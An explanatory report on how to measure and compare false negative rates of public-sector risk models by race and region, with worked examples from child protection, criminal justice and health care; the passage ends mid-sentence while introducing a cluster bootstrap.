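# Racial and regional gaps in the false negative rates of public-sector risk models: how to measure and reduce them

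## What public-sector risk models do and what it means to miss a case

A public-sector risk model is a statistical model that scores each person or case on the chance of a specific future event, such as a child's removal from home or a patient's death in hospital. Public agencies rarely have the staff to look closely at everyone, so they use the scores to decide whom to look at first. Every such model misses some of the people it is meant to find. The share it misses often differs between racial groups and between the counties, districts and offices where an agency works. Anyone who audits or builds such a model needs to know how big those differences are and where they come from.

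### From records to flags

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has one of the best-documented models. Its child abuse hotline has used the model since August 2016 to help decide which calls to investigate. Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2018), who worked on the model, describe it in *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening*. The model uses county records on everyone the call concerns, covering earlier referrals, welfare, jail, juvenile probation and behavioral health. The first version used 71 of the more than 800 variables available. The model does not use the caller's allegations, so it can miss an acute incident that a human screener would catch immediately. It estimates the chance that the county will remove the child from home within two years if it investigates the call. Hotline staff see the estimate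 as a score from 1 to 20, with each step covering 5% of cases.

To use a risk score, somebody must choose a cut-off, the score at or above which the agency flags a case as high risk. Allegheny first set the cut-off at 18, which flagged the top 15% of calls for investigation unless a supervisor objected. For a rebuilt version, the team lowered it to 16, which flagged the top 25%. On test cases from 2010 to 2014, the strongest candidate model flagged 61% of the cases that ended in removal and missed the other 39%. A copy of the original model flagged 54%.

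New York City sets its cut-off by staff capacity. The Administration for Children's Services, the city's child protection agency, has a quality assurance unit that can review about 3,000 of roughly 50,000 investigations a year. According to NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), a model ranks open investigations by the chance of severe harm, and the unit reviews those ranked highest. The city defines severe harm as a substantiated allegation of physical or sexual abuse in the next 24 months.

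That limit caps the number of cases any model could catch. Suppose, for illustration, that severe harm followed 5,000 of the 50,000 investigations. A perfect ranking would fill all 3,000 places with cases from this group and still miss the other 2,000, or 40%. The city's entry for the tool doesn't give the number of investigations that harm followed or the share the model missed, so an outsider cannot tell how close the real figures are to these. A miss is also less serious in New York, where the family is already under investigation and loses an extra check on the investigators' work, than it can be in Allegheny, where a missed call can mean that nobody visits.

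In health care, the predicted event may be only hours away. Hospitals use early-warning models to raise an alarm about sepsis, the body's uncontrolled response to an infection, before a patient deteriorates. *KAISEN* (2026), which sets out a method for auditing clinical models group by group, prioritizes the missed-case rate for these models because the risk of death rises sharply with each hour of delay. For a model that predicts death in hospital, it prioritizes calibration instead. Public agencies also disagree about which error matters most.

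Courts and prisons use risk models to estimate whether someone will reoffend. The best-known is COMPAS, a US tool that draws on criminal history and a questionnaire. As Chouldechova and colleagues recount, the news organization ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than White ones, and that it missed a larger share of the White defendants who went on to reoffend. Catalonia's prisons use a tool called RisCanvi. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) tested possible replacements for it and found that a simple scoring system predicted as well as a far more complex model.

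These tools predict a recorded event, called the outcome label, which can be a poor stand-in for the harm the agency cares about. Samant, an attorney at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), points out that a recidivism tool measures the odds of an arrest, not of a crime, and that a child's removal from home does not prove maltreatment.

### The four cells

Once the agency has set a cut-off and enough time has passed to see what happened, every person falls into one of four cells. This table uses made-up data for 1,000 people, of whom the model flagged 200.

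| Constructed example | Event happened | Event did not happen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 40 (missed cases) | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

All the standard error measures come from dividing one of these numbers by another.

| Measure | What it divides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False negative rate (FNR) | Missed cases by all people to whom the event happened: 40 / 100 | 40% |
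| Recall (sensitivity, true positive rate) | Flagged people who had the event by all people to whom it happened: 60 / 100 | 60% |
| False omission rate (FOR) | Missed cases by all people not flagged: 40 / 800 | 5% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | Flagged people without the event by all people without it: 140 / 900 | 15.6% |
| Precision (positive predictive value) | Flagged people who had the event by all flagged people: 60 / 200 | 30% |
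| Base rate | All people to whom the event happened by everyone: 100 / 1,000 | 10% |

The false negative rate and the false omission rate are easy to mix up because both count the same 40 people, who had the event but were not flagged. The false negative rate divides them by the 100 people who had the event, which gives 40%. The false omission rate divides them by the 800 people whom the model left unflagged, which gives 5%. An agency and a critic could therefore both be right if the agency reported that 95% of unflagged people did not have the event and the critic reported that the model missed 40% of the people who had it.

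Overall accuracy is a worse guide than either. The constructed model classifies 820 of the 1,000 people correctly, while a model that flagged nobody would classify 900 correctly and miss all 100 cases.

All of these figures except the base rate, which describes the population, change with the cut-off. Suppose the agency lowers the cut-off, so that it flags 320 people and catches 80 of the 100. The false negative rate falls from 40% to 20%, but the false positive rate rises from 15.6% to 26.7% and precision falls from 30% to 25%. A false negative rate therefore means little without the cut-off used to produce it.

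*Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) describes a 2019–2020 audit of a national child-welfare model in a Latin American country. The model used 280 variables from seven administrative sources, over a dataset of 3.9 million children. Its recall was 73%, so it had classified roughly one in four of the children whom the authorities separated from their families as not at risk. The auditors advised the government to build its explanations for caseworkers around that figure instead of the ROC, a curve that plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible cut-off and gives caseworkers little information about whom the model misses. The institutions that commissioned the audit never published it.

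### Calibration

A risk model is calibrated if its predicted risks match how often the event happens. If it gives 200 people a score of 20%, about 40 of them should go on to have the event. This should also hold within each group being compared, so that a score of 20% corresponds to the same risk for Black and White patients, and for patients in different districts.

Allegheny's scores are ranks rather than percentages, so the test of calibration is whether the same score goes with the same removal rate in each group. Among children who scored 20 on the copy of the original model, Chouldechova and colleagues found that the county had removed 50% of the Black children and 30% of the White children. A White child with a score of 20 had about the same chance of removal as a Black child with a score of 18. A model can also be miscalibrated for patients as a whole. *Where Is a Prediction Model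 Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) cites reports that APACHE IVa, a severity score for intensive care, has predicted too many hospital deaths in recent groups of patients.

To check calibration, an auditor takes people with the same score and finds what share of them had the event. To get the false negative rate, the auditor takes the people who had the event and finds what share of them scored below the cut-off. A model can be calibrated in two groups and still miss a larger share of the cases in one group than in the other.

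### How agencies record race

An auditor can calculate all of these rates for each group if the agency knows who belongs to which group, but its information about race is often second-hand. Patients may report their own race on a form, but a child who is the subject of a hotline call usually has no chance to do so. The entry may instead come from a caller who hardly knows the family, or from a worker who judges by appearance or copies an older record, and the database may not show which.

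Agencies and researchers then sort the answers into a few categories and often merge the small ones. The Allegheny data had seven: Black, White, Unknown, Other, Mixed, Hispanic and Asian. When Chouldechova and colleagues plotted error rates by race, they showed five categories, with no separate line for Hispanic or Asian children, and their calibration charts covered only Black and White children. Rates for small groups are noisy, which is a fair reason to merge them, but merging hides any gap within "Other". In one of the rebuilt models, "Unknown", which is not a race, differed from the other categories more than they differed from each other.

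Blank race fields can also hide missed cases. Families with little past contact with the agency may well have both a low score and an empty race field. If 100 Black children have the event and the model misses 40, the false negative rate is 40%. But if 20 of the 40 missed children are recorded as "Unknown", the auditor sees 80 Black children who had the event and 20 misses, and reports a rate of 25%.

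### What counts as a region, and why it overlaps with race

An administrative region is an area or office through which an agency runs its work, such as a county, health board, district or regional office. In US child welfare, the state agency generally sets policy and local agencies deal with families, as StateScoop's *Why don’t more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?* explains. The region may then be a county with its own model, like Allegheny, and a family across the county line may face no model. Regions also exist inside a single agency. New York's agency plans its staffing by borough but investigates through field offices. *The Accuracy Trap* (2026) compared the Inner Toronto and Outer Toronto teams of one Canadian child welfare agency, using scores that a language model had drawn from 37,201 case notes on 583 families. Average scores differed significantly between the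 two areas. An auditor has to decide whether "region" means where the family lives or which office holds the file, since the two can differ when a family moves during a case.

Race and region overlap because people of different races tend to live in different places, and agencies divide up their work by place. A model can therefore have a racial gap in its overall false negative rates even if it has none within any district. In a hypothetical example, a model misses 30% of cases in a northern district and 50% in a southern one, regardless of race. If 80% of the Black people who have the event live in the south and 80% of the White people who have it live in the north, the false negative rate is 46% for Black people and 34% for White people.

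A model can also use place directly as an input. Defector's *New York's Use Of AI For Family Policing* (2026), a critical account that relies on an investigation by The Markup, reports that the original New York model used 279 variables, including the family's neighborhood. The agency audited that model and found "substantial variation across race/ethnic groups". The city has since retrained it and describes the current inputs only in general terms, as administrative data on past and current child welfare involvement.

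The *Predictive Risk Model FAQ*, a handout from advocates of these models, advises states to leave race and geography out of the models and to test performance across demographic groups. An agency that follows both pieces of advice still has to keep race and region in its database to compute false negative rates for each group.

### How widely agencies use risk models in 2026

These models remain the exception in US child protection. The Administration for Children and Families (ACF), the federal agency that funds and oversees state child welfare programs, reported in *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (March 5, 2026) that most agencies still depend on manual tools with pre-set questions and weights.

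Counts of the places using these models vary with what is included. ACLU's *Family Surveillance by Algorithm* (2021) found that predictive tools were in use in at least 11 states and had been considered in at least 26 states and Washington, D.C. In December 2025 StateScoop reported on a federal roundtable of 21 state and local agencies, where only California, Colorado, Oregon and Pennsylvania had counties using such models. In 2026 FREOPP, a think tank that favors the models, listed Allegheny and Northampton counties in Pennsylvania, several Colorado counties, Los Angeles County and the whole state of Idaho. That list is incomplete because it omits New York City.

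New York City's count of algorithmic tools includes many that are not risk models. In 2025, 19 city agencies reported 86 tools, up from 55 a year earlier. The child protection agency reported six, including one that forecasts caseloads. Agencies decide what to report, which the state comptroller's audit raised as a weakness, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

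Federal funding is bringing the models to more places. In August 2026 ACF awarded $6 million to ten jurisdictions: Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation (OFA Peer TA, *ACF Awards $6 Million to 10 Jurisdictions*, 2026). Each gets about $600,000 for a three-year pilot planned to start on September 30 (StateScoop, *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions*). States outside the program can claim a 50% federal match for certain costs.

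Not every grant will produce a score for danger to a child. Nebraska plans to have its own staff build a statewide system that will identify children at higher risk of abuse or neglect, among other uses, according to Nebraska DHHS's *Nebraska Selected for Federal Grant to Advance Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare* (2026). Indiana will use its money to match foster children with families, Focal News reported in *Indiana DCS Launches Pilot to Match Foster Children Using Algorithm* (2026).

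In *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026), ACF expects each grantee to explain how it will set its risk thresholds, evaluate them and judge whether they suit the jurisdiction. It also bars grantees, as far as the law permits, from spending the grant money on "DEI- or DEIA-related research" (research on diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility). The clause does not specify whether an audit of missed cases by race would count.

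## Choosing which error to compare

Before computing any rates, an auditor has to choose which error to compare between groups. The choice depends mostly on what the agency does after the model flags someone. If the agency offers help, the people the model misses go without it, so the false negative rate is a natural measure. If the agency investigates or detains people, the harm comes from wrongful flags, and the group with the lower false negative rate may fare worse.

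### Flags that help and flags that burden

Two models can predict nearly the same event but flag people for different purposes. In Los Angeles, the City Attorney's Office worked with university researchers on a model that estimates who will have a new jail booking or misdemeanor case within six months. *Case Study* (Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues, 2020) reports that the office wanted to prepare social service plans in advance for about 150 people at the highest risk. If one of them had a new case, prosecutors could offer treatment or another diversion instead of an ordinary sentence. Someone the model missed would face the next case without a plan.

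That reasoning depends on the assumption that the extra attention helps people. The team acknowledged this and said a working program should test the assumption regularly and rethink its fairness analysis if it proved wrong. Auditors of other models described as "helpful" should ask for the same test, because that description usually comes from the agency.

COMPAS also predicts reoffending, but Broward County, Florida, mainly used its scores to decide whether to release or detain defendants before trial. ProPublica reported on its racial gaps in *Machine Bias* (2016), by Angwin, Larson and colleagues, and gave the figures in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. That analysis followed 7,214 defendants for two years, counted a new arrest as reoffending and treated every medium or high score as a flag.

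| COMPAS, Broward County | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

A defendant who hopes to go home before trial wants a low score, whether or not he later reoffends. White reoffenders were far more likely than Black reoffenders to get a mistakenly low COMPAS score, and Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their White counterparts to get a mistakenly high one. Both differences favored White defendants, but an auditor who looked only at the first row might conclude that COMPAS worked better for Black defendants.

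Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, disputed the analysis. According to ProPublica, the company argued that the test was unbiased because it sorted Black and White defendants correctly at about the same rate. ProPublica replied that the test looks very different to people wrongly classified as future criminals. Both descriptions fit the table. A judge deciding how far to trust a high score will care about precision, while a defendant who won't reoffend has more reason to care about the false positive rate.

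In benefit fraud models, too, the group with fewer missed cases can have more wrongful flags. Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used one such model to choose which claims to investigate for a benefit paid to parents who stay home with a sick child. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* drew on 6,129 investigations from 2017. Among people who had made no mistake on their application, the model was 2.4 times as likely to flag those with a foreign background as those with a Swedish background. It was also more likely to miss mistakes by people with a Swedish background.

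Precision was 1.2 times as high for people with a foreign background, so the model appeared to work better for them by that measure. According to Lighthouse Reports, governments often prefer precision, while civil rights groups tend to look at who is investigated. Lighthouse Reports also found that investigations can leave people without benefits they are entitled to, which weakens the agency's defense that a wrongful selection puts nobody at a disadvantage because a human investigator always makes the final decision.

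### Child protection, where a flag may do both

Child protection is harder to classify. An investigator's visit may get a child out of danger or bring the family help with housing or drug treatment. It may also start a process that ends with the state taking a child who would have been safe at home. The same visit can benefit one person in a household and burden another.

Child protection in Queensland, Australia, illustrates how much this matters. For each investigation, workers there fill in a Family Risk Assessment, which scores 28 items such as earlier investigations and a parent's criminal record. The tool rates children as low, moderate or high risk and recommends intervention for those rated high. In *An evaluation of the racial equity of the actuarial Family risk assessment*, Jenkins and Tilbury (2024) followed 17,851 children whom the state had investigated in 2018 to see which it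 investigated again within 12 months.

| Queensland Family Risk Assessment | Indigenous children | Non-Indigenous children |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, new investigation | 1,071 | 974 |
| Not flagged, new investigation (missed cases) | 684 | 1,403 |
| Flagged, no new investigation | 2,209 | 2,920 |
| Not flagged, no new investigation | 2,312 | 6,278 |
| False negative rate | 39.0% | 59.0% |
| False positive rate | 48.9% | 31.7% |

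If a flag mainly helps a child, the tool fails non-Indigenous children, because it misses most of those who come back to the agency's attention. Jenkins and Tilbury accept that a missed case is a lost opportunity to intervene, but conclude that the tool is unfair to Indigenous children. Nearly half of the Indigenous children who had no further investigation got a high-risk rating. These extra flags affect families who already face far more state intervention. In 2019–20, Indigenous children in Queensland were 6.5 times as likely as other children to live in out-of-home care, and Australia has a history of forcibly removing Indigenous children from their parents.

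Earlier evaluations of US versions of the tool were more favorable, but they compared how often children in the same risk category returned to the child protection system, which is close to comparing precision. An affiliate of the tool's developer was among the evaluators. In Michigan, 28% of African American children and 30% of White children rated very high risk had a new substantiated report within a year. The Queensland counts give a precision of 33% for Indigenous children and 25% for non-Indigenous children, so a flag was, if anything, more often correct for Indigenous children. Jenkins and Tilbury reject this comparison where base rates differ, as they did in Queensland (28% and 21%).

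Other researchers put more weight on missed cases. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, studied how Allegheny County's hotline staff used its risk model. They consider misses very harmful, since a child stays in a home where maltreatment later becomes bad enough for foster care. They also argue that an investigation may help a family even if the child isn't removed, for example by bringing services into the home. Two of the three researchers built the model for the county, so it would be useful to have independent researchers assess the same question. Their argument also assumes that the county removes only children who were actually maltreated, which they concede isn't always true.

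Neither study can settle the matter, because neither measured what an intervention does for a family. Rittenhouse and colleagues say plainly that they don't know the costs and benefits of an investigation or how these vary by race. The Queensland flags were also only recommendations. Staff opened a case for 37% of the flagged Indigenous children and 39% of the flagged non-Indigenous children, so most wrongful flags probably did less harm than the false positive rate suggests. (The gap survived in the staff's own decisions, which wrongly brought in 23% of Indigenous children and 17% of non-Indigenous children.)

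Counts of wrongful flags can also include families who needed help. If a flag leads to help that works and the family never comes to the agency's attention again, the child is counted as a false positive. When the predicted event is removal, so is a child whose family needed support but not a removal. Rittenhouse and colleagues partly avoid this problem with a second definition, under which an investigation is unnecessary only if it substantiates no allegation. Auditors of child protection models would do well to report the false positive rate under both definitions.

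A model's official purpose may not determine what happens to the people it flags. The Latin American model in *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* was supposed to identify children who needed support, but it predicted entry into a program that separates children from their families. A missed case could be a child who lost out on early support, or a family that avoided scrutiny it had good reason to fear. To know which, an auditor would have to find out what caseworkers did with the scores.

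For child protection, the defensible course is to compare both false negative and false positive rates, and to say which the agency considers worse and why. The false negative rate deserves more weight where a flag leads only to an offer that parents can refuse, such as home visits, but the case for giving it priority is much weaker where a flag triggers a compulsory investigation.

### Three quantities called "false negatives"

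An auditor who chooses to compare missed cases still has to check what other studies mean by "false negatives". Researchers use the term for at least three quantities: the false negative rate, the false omission rate, and missed cases as a share of everyone in the group.

In the constructed example below, group B is the 1,000 people from the four-cell table earlier in the report. Group A is another 1,000 people, among whom the event is twice as common and the model flags more people.

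| Constructed example | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who had the event | 200 | 100 |
| People the model did not flag | 500 | 800 |
| Missed cases | 60 | 40 |
| False negative rate (missed cases / people who had the event) | 30% | 40% |
| False omission rate (missed cases / people not flagged) | 12% | 5% |
| Missed cases / everyone in the group | 6% | 4% |

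Group B has the higher false negative rate, which means that a person who is going to have the event is more likely to go unflagged in group B. But an unflagged person is more likely to have the event in group A, which also has more missed cases per 1,000 people.

Simple arithmetic connects the three:

- Missed cases as a share of everyone = false negative rate × base rate. For group A this is 30% × 20% = 6%, and for group B it is 40% × 10% = 4%.
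- False omission rate = missed cases as a share of everyone ÷ the share not flagged. For group A this is 6% ÷ 50% = 12%, and for group B it is 4% ÷ 80% = 5%.

A group in which the event is common can therefore look badly served on the second and third measures even if the model finds a larger share of its cases. But a doctor deciding whether to leave a low-scoring patient alone still needs the false omission rate, and a manager estimating how many cases will be missed among next year's referrals needs missed cases as a share of everyone.

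In *Differential behaviour of a risk score for emergency hospital admission by demographics*, Thoma, Rogers and colleagues (2024) study SPARRA, a score that estimates the risk of an emergency hospital admission within a year for about 80% of Scotland's population. They measure "false negatives" with the false omission rate, which is the share of people scoring below a given cut-off who then had an emergency admission or died. They consider these errors somewhat more worrying than false positives because those people may have missed out on treatment. That is a good reason to care about missed cases, but it better supports using the false negative rate, which is the share scoring below the cut-off among people who went on to have an emergency admission or die.

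The Allegheny study appears to use the share of everyone. Rittenhouse and colleagues define a false negative as a referral that staff screened out and that involved a child whom the county placed in foster care within six months. Their table doesn't name the divisor, but its false positive figures reveal it:

- Pennsylvania law requires an investigation of every referral in the more serious category, child abuse. With every case flagged, a true false positive rate would be 100%. The table has 94% for White children before the model came into use, so the divisor is not the referrals without a placement.
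- Among the other referrals, most of which allege neglect, roughly nine in ten investigations led to no removal within three months. Dividing by investigated referrals would therefore give a figure somewhere near 90%. The table has 37% for White children, which makes sense only as a share of all referrals.

The false negative figures in the same table, which presumably have the same divisor, lie between 1% and 3%. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the strongest rebuilt version of the Allegheny model missed 39% of removals. Someone who put the two side by side might think that the county had almost stopped missing cases, when much of the difference comes from what each study divides by. (The newer study also covers decisions by staff rather than by the model alone, and a shorter period.)

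The table below gives the same comparison for Queensland and COMPAS. Its last two columns are calculated from the four cells that each study reported.

| Tool and group | False negative rate | False omission rate | Missed cases as a share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queensland, Indigenous | 39.0% | 22.8% | 10.9% |
| Queensland, non-Indigenous | 59.0% | 18.3% | 12.1% |
| COMPAS, Black | 28.0% | 35.0% | 14.4% |
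| COMPAS, White | 47.7% | 28.8% | 18.8% |

In both places, the group with the lower false negative rate has the higher false omission rate.

The measures also differ in how sensitive they are to errors in the data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found an error in how ProPublica had built its data set, which gave a two-year reoffending rate of 45.1% instead of 36.2%. The error had little effect on the false negative rate. If the surplus reoffenders have scores like those of the other reoffenders, removing them reduces the missed cases and the total number of reoffenders in the same proportion. The false omission rate falls, however, because its divisor also includes people who did not reoffend. By a rough calculation, reducing the number of reoffenders to match the corrected rate lowers the false omission rate for all defendants from 31% to about 24%, while the false negative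 rate stays at 37%. The last two columns for COMPAS are therefore probably too high, though the first should be about right.

### Why recall works better when places are limited

Many programs can reach only a small share of the people who need them. Johnson County, Kansas, could offer mental health outreach to only 500 people over four months, and wanted to find those most likely to be jailed within a year. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) worked on this and three similar problems. In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, they argue that auditors of such programs should compare recall, which here means the share of people in need whom the program reaches.

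If recall is equal across groups, people in need have the same chance of getting a place whatever their group. Computer scientists call this equality of opportunity. Equal recall also means equal false negative rates, so the choice between the two measures matters only when the groups' rates differ and the auditor expresses the gap as a ratio.

Suppose two groups each contain 1,000 people who will return to jail, and the program reaches 120 of them in the first group and 60 in the second. Recall is 12% in the first group and 6% in the second, so those in the first group are twice as likely to get help. The false negative rates are 88% and 94%, a ratio of only 1.07, which a reader could mistake for near equality. The program has so few places that even an excellent model would have a false negative rate close to 100% in both groups.

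When a model misses very few cases, however, the recall ratio can hide a large relative difference in misses. If a model catches 98% of cases in one group and 96% in the other, the recall ratio is only 1.02, but the second group's false negative rate is twice the first's (4% against 2%). The gap in percentage points is the same for both measures, so an auditor should report it and the underlying rates along with any ratio.

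Recall also fits with how these programs judge their models. An agency with a fixed number of places usually wants as many as possible to go to people who will have the event, which means high precision. For a given data set and number of places, a model with higher precision also has higher overall recall, because both depend on the number of correct flags. This holds only for the population as a whole. The unadjusted models in all four projects had sizable recall gaps between groups, and in Johnson County recall was about 50% higher for White people than for others.

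Groups with equal recall can receive different numbers of places. If 200 people in one group and 100 in another have the need, a recall of 30% in both requires 60 correct flags in the first and 30 in the second. Recall also doesn't count wrongful flags. That is tolerable if a wrongful flag leads only to an unneeded offer of help. But one of the four projects chose apartment buildings in San Jose, California, for safety inspections, which protect tenants and may cost owners money. The researchers compared recall between richer and poorer neighborhoods, which makes sense for tenants, but an owner might reasonably ask about the false positive rate.

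### A short procedure for choosing

1. Write down what happens to people after a flag and what happens without one, using records of what staff did. Note who gains and who bears the cost.
2. If a flag mainly helps, compare false negative rates. If the program can reach only a small share of the people in need, report recall for each group at the actual number of places.
3. If a flag mainly brings investigation, detention or loss of money, compare false positive rates first. Report false negative rates next to them, and don't count a lower one as an advantage for the group.
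4. If a flag can do both, compare both rates. Ask the agency to state which error it considers worse before it sees the results by group.
5. Before comparing the results with another study, find out what that study divided its missed cases by. If it gives the four counts, recalculate.
6. Publish the four counts for every group, so that people who would have chosen another measure can compute it themselves.

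## Computing the rates by race and by region

A false negative rate is the number of misses divided by the number of cases, and most audit mistakes happen before or after that division. An auditor can test a model on records it was fitted to, apply a cut-off that staff don't use, or treat a gap of a few percentage points as real when one group had only 40 cases. It helps to work in a fixed order: getting held-out data, applying the cut-off as staff use it, counting cases and misses in each group, comparing the groups, putting an interval around each gap, and then comparing races within each region.

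Los Angeles County's child protection model is a good worked example because its builders published enough figures for an outsider to redo the calculations. In *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model* (2021), Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues describe how they built and tested it. The county's Department of Children and Family Services (DCFS) has used the model since August 2021 to pick out open investigations that need closer supervision. The model estimates the chance that the county will place a child in foster care within 24 months, using 292 inputs from child protection records that exclude race and geography. When it flags an investigation for "enhanced support", supervisors are supposed to consult earlier and bring in services sooner. The families are already under investigation, so those the model misses mainly lose extra help, which makes the false negative rate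 a sensible place to start.

### Held-out records

Models usually do better on the records used to fit them than on new ones, so an auditor should compute error rates on records kept out of the fitting. The Los Angeles team took every referral from 2016 and 2017 that the hotline had sent for investigation, which gave 278,465 "child-referrals", one row for each child in each referral. The team fitted the model on 75% of these rows and kept the other 69,403 for testing.

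They also kept all of a child's rows, and all the children in a referral, together in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise, the model could be tested on a boy after being fitted to data that included his sister's record, with the same parents and much the same history. The measured false negative rate would then be too low.

The test rows come from the same two years as the fitting data, so they can't show how well the model worked when it launched in 2021. Rows from a later year would have provided a harder and more realistic test. The test rows also cover only investigated children. Hotline staff screened out about 63,000 other child-referrals in the same period, and the published rates don't count any of those children who later entered foster care as missed cases.

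Auditors should also check that an agency's documents agree on the size of the test set, since fewer rows would mean wider intervals. Los Angeles County DCFS's *The Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Pilot* (2022) reports 37,981 rows for what appears to be the same model, perhaps because someone kept fewer rows per child.

### The cut-off as staff use it

In the published error rates, a child counts as flagged if the score is in the top 10%. In practice, the investigation must also include at least one child aged 10 or younger, so a family with only teenagers never gets a flag, however high the score. The published rates seem to leave this condition out, so the real false negative rate for teenagers is probably higher. A flag also covers the whole investigation, so a low-scoring child gets the extra support if a sibling scores high enough. An auditor with access to the records should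 apply both the age condition and the investigation-wide flag, and count a child as missed only if the investigation got no flag.

Which false negative rate is most useful also depends on the purpose of the flag. About a third of the placed children entered foster care as a result of the investigation that the model was scoring, which left little time for support to prevent the placement. The county placed the other two-thirds after a later report, but the published rates combine the two groups. An auditor should ask for a separate rate for the larger group, because it would be more informative about the program.

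Agencies also add cut-offs as they find new uses for a score. During the original pilot, the county also used low scores to select closed investigations of Black children, so that reviewers could ask whether those investigations had been necessary. In July 2025 it began applying low scores to new investigations (Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues, 2026, addendum to *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model*). In the offices testing this, an investigation in the bottom half of scores can be reviewed for early closure if it also meets conditions such as having no allegation of physical or sexual abuse.

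This second cut-off needs its own false negative rate, which is the share of later placements that come from the bottom half. The 2021 report indicates that the county placed fewer than 5% of the low-scoring children within 24 months, compared with 13.8% of all investigated children, so the bottom half could account for up to roughly 18% of all placements (5% × 50% ÷ 13.8%). The extra conditions and the staff review should catch some of these cases. The county planned to track what happened to the children for three months from May 2026.

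### Counts for each group

For each racial group, the Los Angeles team published the number of child-referrals, the placement rate, precision and recall. Those four figures are enough to rebuild the four cells. For Black children:

- Placements: 12,497 × 19.7% = about 2,460.
- Flagged and placed: 2,460 × 48.4% = about 1,190.
- Missed cases: 2,460 − 1,190 = about 1,270.
- All flagged: 1,190 ÷ 58.0% = about 2,050, of whom about 860 had no placement.

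The table gives the same calculation for each group, with counts of placements and misses rounded to the nearest ten.

| Los Angeles test set | Black | White | Hispanic | Asian or Pacific Islander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child-referrals | 12,497 | 7,274 | 41,950 | 1,951 |
| Placed in foster care | 2,460 | 940 | 5,580 | 160 |
| Missed cases | 1,270 | 550 | 3,500 | 100 |
| False negative rate | 51.6% | 58.2% | 62.8% | 61.6% |
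| False positive rate | 8.6% | 5.4% | 4.4% | 1.6% |

The model missed more than half of the placements in every group. It missed the smallest share among Black children, who also had the highest false positive rate. Their higher base rate probably explains part of both differences.

Los Angeles County DCFS told the public that the model was "performing similarly across groups". This claim is fair for precision, which ranged from 53% to 58% in the three largest groups, but hard to defend for recall, which was 48% for Black children and 37% for Hispanic children.

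Rebuilding the cells also reveals errors in the published text. The 2021 report gives the placement rate among unflagged children as 8% in one place and 9% in another, while the rebuilt counts give 9.1%. The 2026 addendum repeats the 8% and wrongly states that the model's AUC of 0.830 means it classified 83% of test cases correctly. AUC (the area under the ROC curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen child who was later placed scores higher than a randomly chosen child who was not. At the 10% cut-off, the model classified about 88% of cases correctly, compared with 86% for a model that flagged nobody.

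AUC also cannot replace the false negative rate when comparing groups, because it averages over every possible cut-off, while supervisors see the results of only one. In Los Angeles, AUC was lowest for Black children (0.805) and highest for White children (0.845), although the model missed a smaller share of placements among Black children than among White children.

### Differences and ratios

The gap between White and Black children is 58.2 − 51.6 = 6.6 percentage points, and the gap between Hispanic and Black children is 11.2 points. These gaps are 1.13 and 1.22 as ratios of false negative rates, and 1.16 and 1.30 as ratios of recall. A count is easier to picture than a ratio. If the model's recall for Hispanic children had matched its recall for Black children, it would have identified about 620 more placements of Hispanic children in the test set.

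An auditor should choose the reference group before looking at the results and compare groups with each other instead of with the overall rate. Hispanic children make up 60% of the Los Angeles test set, so comparing their false negative rate with the overall rate of 59.2% largely compares them with themselves, which shrinks their gap to 3.6 points.

Some audits use less familiar ratios. The Veterans Health Administration, which runs health care for US veterans, uses the number of false negatives per true positive, or cases missed for each one caught. In Los Angeles, this ratio is 1.07 for Black children, 1.39 for White children and 1.69 for Hispanic children. The ratio ranks the groups in the same order as the false negative rate, but the differences look larger. A ratio of r corresponds to a false negative rate of r / (1 + r).

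### Intervals

A test set is one sample of cases, and another would have given somewhat different rates. The usual 95% interval for a gap between two groups is

gap ± 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

where p₁ and p₂ are the two false negative rates and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in each group to whom the event happened. For White and Black children the calculation uses 940 and 2,460 placements and gives 6.6 ± 3.7 points, or a range from about 3 to 10. A common mistake is to put in the sizes of the whole groups, 7,274 and 12,497. That would give ± 1.4 and make the gap look far more certain than it is.

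Even ± 3.7 is too narrow, because the formula treats every row as independent. The 69,403 rows describe only 50,906 children, since many children had more than one referral, and the average referral named two children. Siblings share parents, an address and most of their family's history with the agency. The county often places them together, and if the model misses one, it will often miss the others, so ten missed children from four families provide less evidence about the false negative rate than ten from ten families.

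The size of the correction depends on how alike the rows are. If two siblings always had the same result, each pair would count as one observation and the interval would widen by a factor of √2, to about ± 5.3. If a child's repeat referrals also added no new information, it would be about ± 6.1. These figures are rough, and large families could widen the interval further. The gap between White and Black children is therefore probably real, but it could be very small. The 11.2-point gap between Hispanic and Black children (± 2.3 before correction) is much more certain. The 4.6-point gap between Hispanic and White children (± 3.4 before correction) might not be distinguishable from zero after correction.

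With the records in hand, an auditor doesn't need to guess. The standard solution is a cluster bootstrap:

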